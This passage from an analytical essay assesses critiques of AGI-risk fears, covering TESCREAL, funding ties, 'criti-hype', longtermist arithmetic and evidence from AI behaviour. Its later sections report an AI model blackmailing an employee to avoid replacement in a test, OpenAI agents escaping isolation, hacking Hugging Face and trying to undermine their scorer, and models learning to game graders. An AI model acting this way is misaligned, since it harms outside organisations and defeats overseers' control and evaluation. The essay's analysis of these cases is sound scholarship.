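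People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who starts with an estimate of 10 percent because so many prophecies have failed has already accounted for those failures and shouldn't lower the estimate again because of them.

### What the parallels do explain

Religious comparisons are much more useful for understanding how people talk about AI, how they behave in groups and why they build it.

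Singler points out that prophecy usually contains a judgement on how people live now and a call to act before it is too late. Much writing about AGI, whether hopeful or fearful, contains both. This similarity helps to explain why a choice between utopia and extinction holds readers' attention better than a forecast of mixed results.

Many effective altruists pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, which Singler calls a form of secular tithing, though much of the money goes to causes unrelated to AI. The commenter who defended AI worries against Briggs also conceded a resemblance to religion. The commenter has the impression that an unusually large number of senior effective altruists used to be religious fundamentalists or hold other strange beliefs, and thinks both groups are unusually willing to take weird ideas seriously. That willingness could lead people to see a real danger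 early or to believe in an imaginary one.

The parallels are most informative about the motives of people who want to build superhuman machines. Geraci argues that the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and give people reasons to fund robotics. Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest". According to Geraci, some of these authors regard the shift from biological to machine life as morally good as well as inevitable. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined something similar a century ago, and Moynihan quotes his conclusion that the perfection of intelligence requires the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

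Critics usually cite this history to make fear of AI look foolish. But if some of the people who inspired the field would welcome humanity's replacement, everyone else has a reason to pay attention to what they are building.

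## Tracing the idea's origins, funding and commercial use

Some critics trace fear of AGI to a few overlapping movements, examine who funds them, and argue that AI companies now use the fear to attract investors and influence lawmakers. Even if they are right about all of this, AGI could still be dangerous, since people also make money from warning about real dangers. But outsiders would have a reason to give less weight to what insiders say.

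### Seven movements

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, asked why anyone wants to build AGI. They blamed seven movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. The paper appeared in *First Monday*'s special issue "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power".

| Movement | Central belief | Some leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
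| Extropianism | Intelligence and growth should expand without limit, helped by free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
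| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions | Nick Bostrom, Hilary Greaves |

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres read the writings of the movements' leaders, collected journalists' reports about their projects and finances, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

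The financial links are the best-supported part of the argument. They show that people who feared superintelligence, or longed for it, helped create the companies now trying to build it. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists these links, drawing on the paper. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In 2010 Demis Hassabis secured Thiel's money for DeepMind after the institute's Singularity Summit. Thiel, Elon Musk and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the largest effective altruist funder, later added $30 million. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and $500 million of the first $704 million they raised came from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later committed an enormous fraud.

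Other links are weaker. Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

Gebru and Torres also claim that the bundle descends from eugenics. Francis Galton coined that word in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Julian Huxley, who popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres treat transhumanism as the source of the other movements, and call its modern version, in which individuals choose their own enhancements, a second wave of eugenics.

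They also cite evidence that the old attitudes survived. In 1996, members of an Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of the racist messages and apologised for it in 2023. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that would have marked a candidate down for an average IQ.

Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody should try to build AGI, partly on separate engineering grounds. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do. A system meant to do anything has no defined job, so no set of tests can show that it is safe. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to do many tasks, including summarising papers and solving mathematical problems. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru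 and Torres want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

This argument does not depend on the history involving Galton. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without that history, arguing that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify the goals they choose. Yudkowsky also thinks nobody should build AGI, though he is a central figure in the movements that make up the bundle.

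### Do the seven belong together?

The most detailed objection comes from Brennan, a writer for *Asterisk*, a magazine that grew out of effective altruism. Brennan grants in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the label is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks delay costs lives, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

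However, Brennan thinks Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or colonise space. Someone who rejects that vision can still accept all five steps of the AGI risk argument.

Gebru and Torres anticipated part of this, saying that not everyone working towards AGI holds these views and that their claim is about what drives the race. Torres answers the point about disagreement by comparing effective altruists with "effective accelerationists", who want AI as fast as possible. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes the comparison: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." At least one accelerationist, Andreessen, accepted the label and called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, as Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest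 AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports.

That answer works for a study of what AI's backers hope for, but it explains fear much less well. Two people can want the same distant future and disagree about whether the next machine will kill everyone, and that disagreement matters more than the shared hope to anyone deciding whether to allow the machine.

The idea's ancestry proves little about whether it is true, and to assume otherwise is the genetic fallacy. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which critics of eugenics still use. Gebru and Torres have a partial reply, because they claim that discriminatory attitudes persist in the present and affect the systems people build. The mailing list and the IQ scores are some evidence for that claim. They are evidence about how those people would treat others if they had power, but not about whether developers can control a superintelligence.

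Brennan is less convincing when attacking Torres's own politics. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan replies that half of all children once died before the age of 15 and that premature babies need ventilators. These are fair points, but Torres could still be right about Silicon Valley even with terrible ideas about economic growth.

### Paying for a field

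In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025), an artist and researcher in Belgrade, criticises existential risk studies, the academic field that examines threats to humanity's survival and future. The field's early definition, from a 2002 essay by Bostrom, counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, which puts a fair, sustainable society that never develops much more technology in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. Grba also complains that scholars in the field prefer to think about AI even though there is far more data on other calamities.

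The first complaint is a good criticism of the definition. Grba is less reliable on Bostrom's argument about AI, wrongly supposing that it depends on natural selection having made intelligent animals domineering.

Some of the best evidence for Grba's case comes from inside the field. In 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, criticised the field's dominant "techno-utopian approach". This combines transhumanism and strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing summed over everyone who ever lives. Cremer and Kemp reported that some colleagues had urged them not to publish, for fear of losing effective altruist funding. This suggests that the funding affected what people were willing to say, which a list of donors cannot show.

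*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines how the AI safety community grew, looking at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. It appeared in the same journal issue as the TESCREAL paper. In their account, these activities reinforce one another because the community recruits newcomers, teaches them which problems matter and then judges their work. Its members go on to jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations. This becomes a problem when a few donors with the same outlook fund most of these activities, though it isn't sinister in itself, since most academic fields train their own judges.

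Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the donor that critics mention most. Müller and Spielkamp state that it directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They take the figure from a funding overview posted on LessWrong in 2023, not from the funder's own accounts, so it is best treated as a rough estimate. As I recall, the figure in that overview covered all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending, not just alignment research.

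Even if the $336 million figure is roughly right, it is less than Bankman-Fried's companies put into Anthropic alone. Donations on this scale are large for a small academic field and could plausibly influence what safety researchers study, but they are too small relative to the AI industry to explain why it is racing.

Müller and Spielkamp also give an example of political access. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy over the next two years. This shows how a funder can place people in a senator's office, but showing influence would require evidence of what Heinrich did differently as a result.

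### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He was mainly complaining about critics and academics who repeat a company's boast as a warning, such as the claim that its product can control people's minds, when they could have checked whether it was true.

Seymour (2026), in *The extinction pitch*, applies the word to the companies' own staff. The essay first ran in Jacobin as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). It begins with Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Seymour doesn't doubt their sincerity, but he thinks the belief is useful to the industry whoever holds it, because a technology that could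 destroy the world must also be worth an enormous investment.

Seymour adds that the belief gives conscientious people a reason to go on building AI, which is to get there before somebody reckless does.

He also argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat, and that people who predict catastrophe go from describing a regular pattern in its output to treating that pattern as a cause of new behaviour. He applies this to the July break-in at Hugging Face, where he says "Nothing went rogue", because OpenAI had set up its models to attack computers. But by his own account the models worked out for themselves that Hugging Face held the answers and got round the restrictions on their network access, and the break-in happened whether or not they really had a goal.

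Identifying the speaker, the audience and the expected gain separately makes it easier to test claims of criti-hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit.

| Speaker | Audience | Message | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company executive | Investors | This will be the most powerful technology in history | Capital |
| Company executive | Researchers and customers | Someone will build it, so it had better be us | Staff and trust |
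| Company executive | Lawmakers | Only firms that can control it should build it | Rules that burden smaller rivals |
| Safety researcher | Donors | This is the world's most important problem | Grants |
| Critic or journalist | Readers | The machine is terrifyingly powerful | An audience |

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* links warnings about AI to fundraising. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay about the dangers of AI, and seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine calls the timing "not coincidental". But investors could also judge Anthropic by its products and sales, and a round that large takes longer than seventeen days to negotiate. Investors evidently don't need warnings of extinction to put money into AI, since Meta was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on computing while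 its executive Nick Clegg dismissed such fears.

Ordinary customers may react differently. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman pitching the Cursed Microwave, which cooks food perfectly, leaves the buyer's family unable to work and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of doing something much worse. Smith and The New Republic could both be right, since the same claim can excite venture capitalists and horrify other people.

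In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares AI companies' warnings to a Ford report announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport intends the analogy to make the companies look ridiculous, and it does. But if Ford did publish such a report, nobody would conclude that the trucks were safe, and the government would order them off the road.

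Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. This gets the order of events wrong, because Good and Vinge worried about superintelligence decades before OpenAI existed. It also conflicts with the TESCREAL account, in which the ideas came first and the companies grew out of them. Seymour's version is compatible with both accounts if sincere believers founded the companies and then discovered that their beliefs appealed to investors.

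### Who gains from regulation?

Economists have long worried that regulators may end up serving the industries they regulate. Applied to AI, the theory is that large companies exaggerate the danger so that lawmakers will require licences and expensive safety tests, which small rivals and people who release models openly can't afford. Sam Altman gave this theory some support in May 2023, when he told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models.

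A company trying to use regulation to hold back its competitors would have welcomed at least some of the rules that OpenAI and others later opposed. *TIME* reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules belonged at the federal level. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

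A better version of the charge is that companies express alarm in general terms but fight particular laws, so that they look responsible while giving up little. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in AI for a 2024 study. The experts worried mostly about weak rules, missing rules, or rules that favoured some aims over others. Müller and Spielkamp explain why fear of superintelligence might suit a company that wants weak rules. Profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't, so the risk never appears on a balance sheet. But preventing the risk does cost money, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when they delayed training runs in 2026.

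The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna pay as much attention to hopes for AGI as to fears of it. In a 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press, they call AGI an excuse for abandoning the social contract. California's governor suggested that AI could help with homelessness, and Eric Schmidt said not to worry about AI's emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Bender and Hanna advise asking anyone who talks about AGI which social problems they are trying to paper over.

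Bender and Hanna also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Amodei, whom critics regard as the industry's leading doomsayer, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Their account shows well how the promise of AGI can help companies avoid regulation, but the episode is poor evidence that fear of AGI does.

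### Warnings from people with something to lose

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later backed down. Coxon accused his former employers of irresponsibility. According to Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, he said that nearly everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic thinks there is a decent chance their systems could kill us all by the end of the decade. That claim is unlikely to have been meant as advertising for either company.

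Academics can gain from their warnings too. Yoshua Bengio, who teaches in Montreal, started a nonprofit in 2025 with about $30 million, some of it from donors who have long funded AI safety. But Bengio was already one of the most cited scientists alive and hardly needed a frightening story to raise money. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres calls it "unfortunate" that Hinton and Bengio joined the doomers, but that doesn't explain why they did.

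Asking who gains can also lead to blaming almost anyone. Seymour sees Coxon's resignation as benefiting AI companies. *Only a few people win from AI hysteria*, a conservative commentary in The Daily Wire, treats the same resignation as a pitch for government regulation, which those companies have spent money to prevent.

Some opponents of the AI industry see fear of existential risk as useful to them. Merchant rejects the extinction story but thinks it may help the movement against big tech. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticise Senator Bernie Sanders, an opponent of billionaires, for hosting a panel on AI's existential threat. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which the socialist magazine Jacobin published eight days before Seymour's piece, Garrison Lovely describes AI's risks as existential and wants to deal with them by confronting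 the industry's power.

### Does the fear depend on future generations?

Critics often say that people fear AGI because of a peculiar kind of moral arithmetic. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> digital people. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or 10<sup>−9</sup>. The expected number of future lives it saves is:

10<sup>58</sup> × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 10<sup>49</sup>

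The project appears 10<sup>40</sup> times better than a health programme certain to save a billion people living today. If the future is assumed to hold that many lives, almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else a government could do.

Torres objects that this reasoning can justify anything. By this logic, if someone warns that your next sneeze will blow up the universe, you should never sneeze again, because the stakes are so high. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging", after a mugger who threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over five dollars. Brennan replies that longtermist philosophers mostly regard such cases as paradoxes to solve, and that people who worry about AI aren't acting on a one-in-a-billion chance, since they generally expect it to arrive this century.

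Nor do they need future generations to make their case. About eight billion people are alive today. If the chance that AI kills all of them is 10 percent, the expected number of deaths is:

0.10 × 8 billion = 800 million

Even a policy that only cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent would save eight million lives in expectation, without counting digital people or space colonies. The table shows when the future population affects the result.

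| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected loss of future lives, using Bostrom's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10<sup>57</sup> |
| 1% | 80 million | 10<sup>56</sup> |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10<sup>52</sup> |
| One in a billion | 8 | 10<sup>49</sup> |

Someone who counts only living people will care a great deal about the first two rows and very little about the last, while anyone who accepts Bostrom's figure has to treat all four as overwhelming emergencies. So longtermism matters most to people who think the danger is tiny. Hubinger, who puts the danger above 10 percent, doesn't need longtermism to justify concern.

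Müller and Spielkamp object that the probability in both calculations is only somebody's opinion about an event with no precedent, unlike the known odds of a coin toss. That is true, but governments also have to rely on informed judgement when they prepare for wars and new diseases.

The critics also object that human dignity can't be added up, so no future benefit, however large, outweighs a violation of someone's rights today. This is a serious objection to the first calculation but a poor reason to ignore the second, because a company that exposes eight billion people to a 10 percent chance of death without asking them has surely violated their rights.

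Longtermism can affect what people are willing to sacrifice to prevent extinction. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough should survive to form "a viable reproductive population", which would leave a chance of reaching the stars someday. Torres is right to find this chilling. Most people who want AI companies to slow down would never accept those deaths, and slowing down doesn't require them.

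Torres agrees that extinction in the ordinary sense would be terrible and that people should care if AGI might cause it, but doubts that anyone has plausibly explained how AGI could do so.

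## Observed AI behaviour and progress, and how each side reads it

Torres's doubt about extinction concerns a machine that nobody has built. Critics have also claimed that existing AI systems don't improve themselves, don't plan against their makers and have no goals, and these claims can be compared with what the systems have done.

### A sceptic's list from 2025

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) criticised *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. El Louadi, who works at a management school in Tunis, wrote that their argument depends on three things: sustained self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness", and lethal misalignment that developers can't fix. He said nobody had observed any of them as of 30 November 2025. He thought scholars should give near-term catastrophe a low probability until "concrete, replicable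 evidence" appeared, but admitted that progress might still accelerate later.

Some of El Louadi's evidence was poor even at the time. One of his charts compares a smooth "observed" line of progress with the sudden leap that an intelligence explosion would bring. He produced the "observed" line by putting the growth in the computing power that companies use for training into a 2020 formula, not by plotting test results. The formula assumes that performance improves smoothly with computing power, so as long as computing power grows steadily, the line will be smooth however the models actually perform.

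Another chart shows spending on AI research rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The gains had to shrink because the best models had already passed 90 percent and the maximum score is 100.

The list itself is much better than the charts.

### Has AI begun to improve itself?

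El Louadi called current models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". They are still statistically trained, but "narrow" is now less accurate. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November 2026 researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. However, mathematics suits AI because computers can check proofs, and neither result shows a machine redesigning itself.

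The evidence has also gone against his claim that progress shows "no inflection point". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it had been doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

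These are largely software tasks, and METR has had to change them. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and were becoming too short to measure the best models. The 27-hour figure comes from newer, harder tasks with checkable answers and may not be strictly comparable with the earlier one-hour figure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people tend to read the trend as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But most jobs include plenty of work that isn't a self-contained task with a checkable answer. A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half of its 27-hour tasks, so it can be very capable and still unreliable.

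Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. The paper didn't find acceleration on the fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, but with only about a year of earlier data, a change would have been hard to detect. Much less is known about whether progress has accelerated in subjects where computers can't check the answers.

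A speed-up could also come from companies spending more. The best public evidence on what AI contributes to its own development comes from Google DeepMind, and it is mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that the lab had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) then reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains.

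The contradiction is partly verbal. Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps to build its successors, which is a weak claim, since computers have helped engineers design computers for decades. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that takes over the design. A steady rate of progress also doesn't show that AI contributed nothing. If each advance is harder to find than the last, as El Louadi's own figures on rising costs suggest, the lab might have slowed down without AI's help. But unlike the interview, the October report gives numbers, and a senior executive has reasons to make the lab's work sound impressive.

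If AI writes most of the code and progress stays steady, something other than coding must be limiting it. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The bottleneck had moved to testing and checking, much as Kevin Kelly's argument about experiments predicts. These are scientists' own impressions, however, and AI researchers may clear their backlog faster than biologists because they can run most of their tests on computers.

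El Louadi is therefore still right about his first item, though mainly because it includes the word "autonomous". People are still involved in the process at DeepMind, and nobody has publicly shown a system that keeps improving itself without human involvement.

### What counts as strategic awareness?

El Louadi never defines "autonomous strategic awareness", so people can argue indefinitely about whether anyone has seen it. He also overlooked evidence from Anthropic, which had reported six months before he wrote that, in a fictional test scenario, one of its models tried to blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced.

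In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into the computer systems of several outside organisations. The largest case was an attack on Hugging Face. Investigators found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigators saw strategic awareness in the sense of working out how people will judge you and planning around them, but nobody has seen it in the sense of a lasting plan against humanity.

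The remaining item, lethal misalignment that can't be fixed, is a bad thing to wait for, because people will have died by the time anyone observes it. El Louadi also wrote, without citing a source, that catastrophic failure rates had fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year". The summer's events make that hard to believe.

The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar case for waiting. He was on the optimistic side, closer to Marc Andreessen than to Bostrom, and argued that governments should wait for evidence of real harm before acting. Gans (2026), in *It’s worse*, says that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack is that evidence and that it arrived much faster than he had imagined. He had said beforehand what kind of thing would change his mind, though the change doesn't prove that he is right.

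### Does an AI have goals?

Seymour would deny that the agents had been planning anything, because he thinks an AI's "goals" only describe its regular output and can't produce new aims such as self-preservation. He also says a language model is a fixed function with no inner life and no continuing existence between uses.

Part of this is a sensible warning about words. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review how readily people see minds in things. In one classic experiment, people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and reported a chase, a conflict and an escape. The researchers separate "as-if" descriptions, which fit what a system does, from stronger claims that it understands or intends anything, and evidence that an as-if description fits isn't enough to support the stronger claims. They suggest the term "agentic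 tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some independence while people still set its objectives and constraints.

The argument for AGI risk requires only that a system behave as if it had goals. To count against this argument, Seymour's objection must be that attributing such goals to a system explains nothing, because it only restates what the system regularly does. An experiment from July 2026 is relevant to that objection.

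During training, a program called a grader scores a model's answers. The answer that scores highly is usually also the one that helps the user, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model is aiming for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to tell. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader would reward.

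The two aims look alike in the models' ordinary output, so the researchers changed what the models had been told about the grader and found that their behaviour changed in response. Scientists normally show that something is a cause in this way. Something inside the model functioned as a goal, though the study doesn't show that o3 feels anything about its grades. The study covers one training run, without the safety training that a public model would get.

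The result also weakens one of El Louadi's arguments. He noted that models flatter their users and took this as excessive deference, the opposite of the cold pursuit of goals that Bostrom predicted. But models that flatter users and models that game their graders may both have learned to get approval from whoever evaluates them.

Seymour compares a language model to a thermostat, which has one response to a cold room. If someone cuts the wire, the room stays cold. The agents in the Hugging Face case behaved more flexibly than that. Seymour thinks they were after the solutions to their tasks and "did what they were instructed to do". But Cotra, one of the investigators, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find the same motive and was wrong. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the automated scorer worked,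 so that they could undermine it. OpenAI had asked for hacking, but not for this. The agents arrived at this intermediate aim themselves, which is the step that Seymour says happens only in Bostrom's imagination.

His point about persistence holds for a language model on its own but not for an agent, which is a model plus software that keeps it working through many steps, as Seymour himself explains.

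The evidence doesn't fit Bostrom's theory perfectly either. He argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay in existence, yet Cotra reports that several agents volunteered for experiments that put their own tasks at risk, and ended their runs early, so that the group could learn something. Bostrom can correctly reply that self-sacrifice makes sense when it serves the goal, but if survival and self-sacrifice both fit the theory, neither is much of a test of it.

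*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) accepts that AI systems are becoming more general but raises a different objection. It argues that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory, since it assumes a mind intelligent enough to overpower everyone but unable to notice that its instructions have become absurd. A truly general intelligence would ask what the instructions were for. The essay argues that language models can't do this. It calls them "plot extenders", which continue whatever story they find themselves in, and argues that the summer's incidents showed the limits of their generality.

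This confuses noticing a problem with caring about it. An embezzler knows what the bank would want and steals anyway. Agents that set out to fool a scorer had worked out what it would object to, so they weren't blindly following the letter of their orders. Even if "plot extender" is the right description, a system that can break into other people's computers but can't ask itself whether it should is hardly reassuring. Archer agrees that such systems are risky and denies only that they are rogue.

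Something without any goals can also do enormous damage. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick gives the example of the Grand Canyon, carved by a river that had no plan and no view about the dirt, which "just happens to be in the way". So AI might still be unsafe even if Seymour were right about goals. Goals still matter, because they change how people can defend themselves. Engineers can dam a river and leave the dam alone for years, but a system that searches for a way round each new barrier needs constant watching.

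### Can a bridge decide to collapse?

In a September 2026 WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quotes, Timnit Gebru said that when a bridge falls down, nobody analyses whether it was ethical or sentient. People ask who built it to be so flimsy, she said, and builders need permits in the first place.

Gebru has objected to humanlike language about AI for years. In an earlier interview, she told The Markup that people should describe whatever capabilities models have. She thought calling the models intelligent helps companies to "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused executives of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk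 Is AI Company CEOs*, introduces the same interview by reporting that leading AI executives had signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump two days before.

Gebru is right about blame, because OpenAI chose to run the test, relaxed its models' usual refusals for it and failed to contain them. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise says that the word "rogue" obscures important issues, though it also reports that researchers are increasingly worried.

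The analogy is less useful for deciding what to do next. In November 1940, a wind of about 40 miles an hour destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, four months after it opened. It was clear who had built the bridge, but its engineers had followed the practice of the time and didn't understand how wind could make a long, light deck twist. Until somebody worked that out, stricter blame alone would not have made bridges of that kind safe. AI developers are in a similar position, because they don't fully understand what training puts into their models.

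Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, says that people see the break-ins either as the result of careless security and testing or as a sign that models are about to escape their creators' control. These readings are compatible, because a lab can be negligent and its models can still be hard to contain once they get out.

English and American common law has long held someone who keeps a tiger generally liable for the injuries it causes, however careful they were, because tigers are dangerous and hard to control. The keeper is liable even though the tiger acts for its own reasons. Similarly, Gebru can hold companies responsible without denying that AI systems have goals, and a safety researcher who says the systems have goals isn't excusing the companies.

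Some writers on the left combine the two views. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* holds that AI clearly poses a catastrophic risk, whether or not it could cause extinction, and asks why ruthless private companies should have such power over the future. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, thinks there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take the labs' claims at face value. He also thinks current technology is on track for AGI, and that scepticism about its abilities has "warped" the judgement of many on the left.

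### Half of the way to what?

Cotra's reading of the Hugging Face attack is the most alarming. She works on loss of control at METR and used to run the technical AI safety programme at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Giving her personal view, she wrote that the attack seemed "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. In *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), an interview about the investigation, she says the attack might be the clearest warning shot we ever get.

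Her description of what the agents did deserves a lot of weight because she helped examine the evidence. The 50 percent figure deserves much less, because nobody knows how much a takeover would involve or what would count as halfway. The agents were after information about a test. A takeover would also require them to keep themselves running permanently against the wishes of the people who control the power and the chips. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, shares her alarm but observes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. They were well coordinated, persistent and unscrupulous enough to do damage without it.

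Gebru, Seymour and Cotra disagree about less than their language suggests. Only some of the questions between them are about facts.

| Question | Kind of question | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI tell the agents to attack Hugging Face? | Fact | No, though it did set them hacking tasks |
| Would better security have stopped them? | Fact | Quite possibly, this time |
| Will more capable agents be harder to contain? | Prediction | Cotra expects so; one summer's incidents can't show it |
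| Should we say that the agents had goals? | Description | Yes in the as-if sense; the evidence doesn't require more |
| Who should answer for the damage? | Blame | The companies, and none of the three argues otherwise |

The prediction in the third row matters most, and neither the bridge nor the thermostat helps with it.

### Predictions that have suffered

The critics' case has weakened more than the defenders' since late 2025, mostly because critics made claims about what AI couldn't do. They were wrong to call the systems narrow and to infer from a smooth trend that the pace would not change. Seymour's "Nothing went rogue" is defensible only if it means that no machine developed a mind of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI systems to gain power largely through the access that people give them, but these agents took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice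 about limited permissions and monitoring has held up very well, though, and OpenAI would have done better to follow it.

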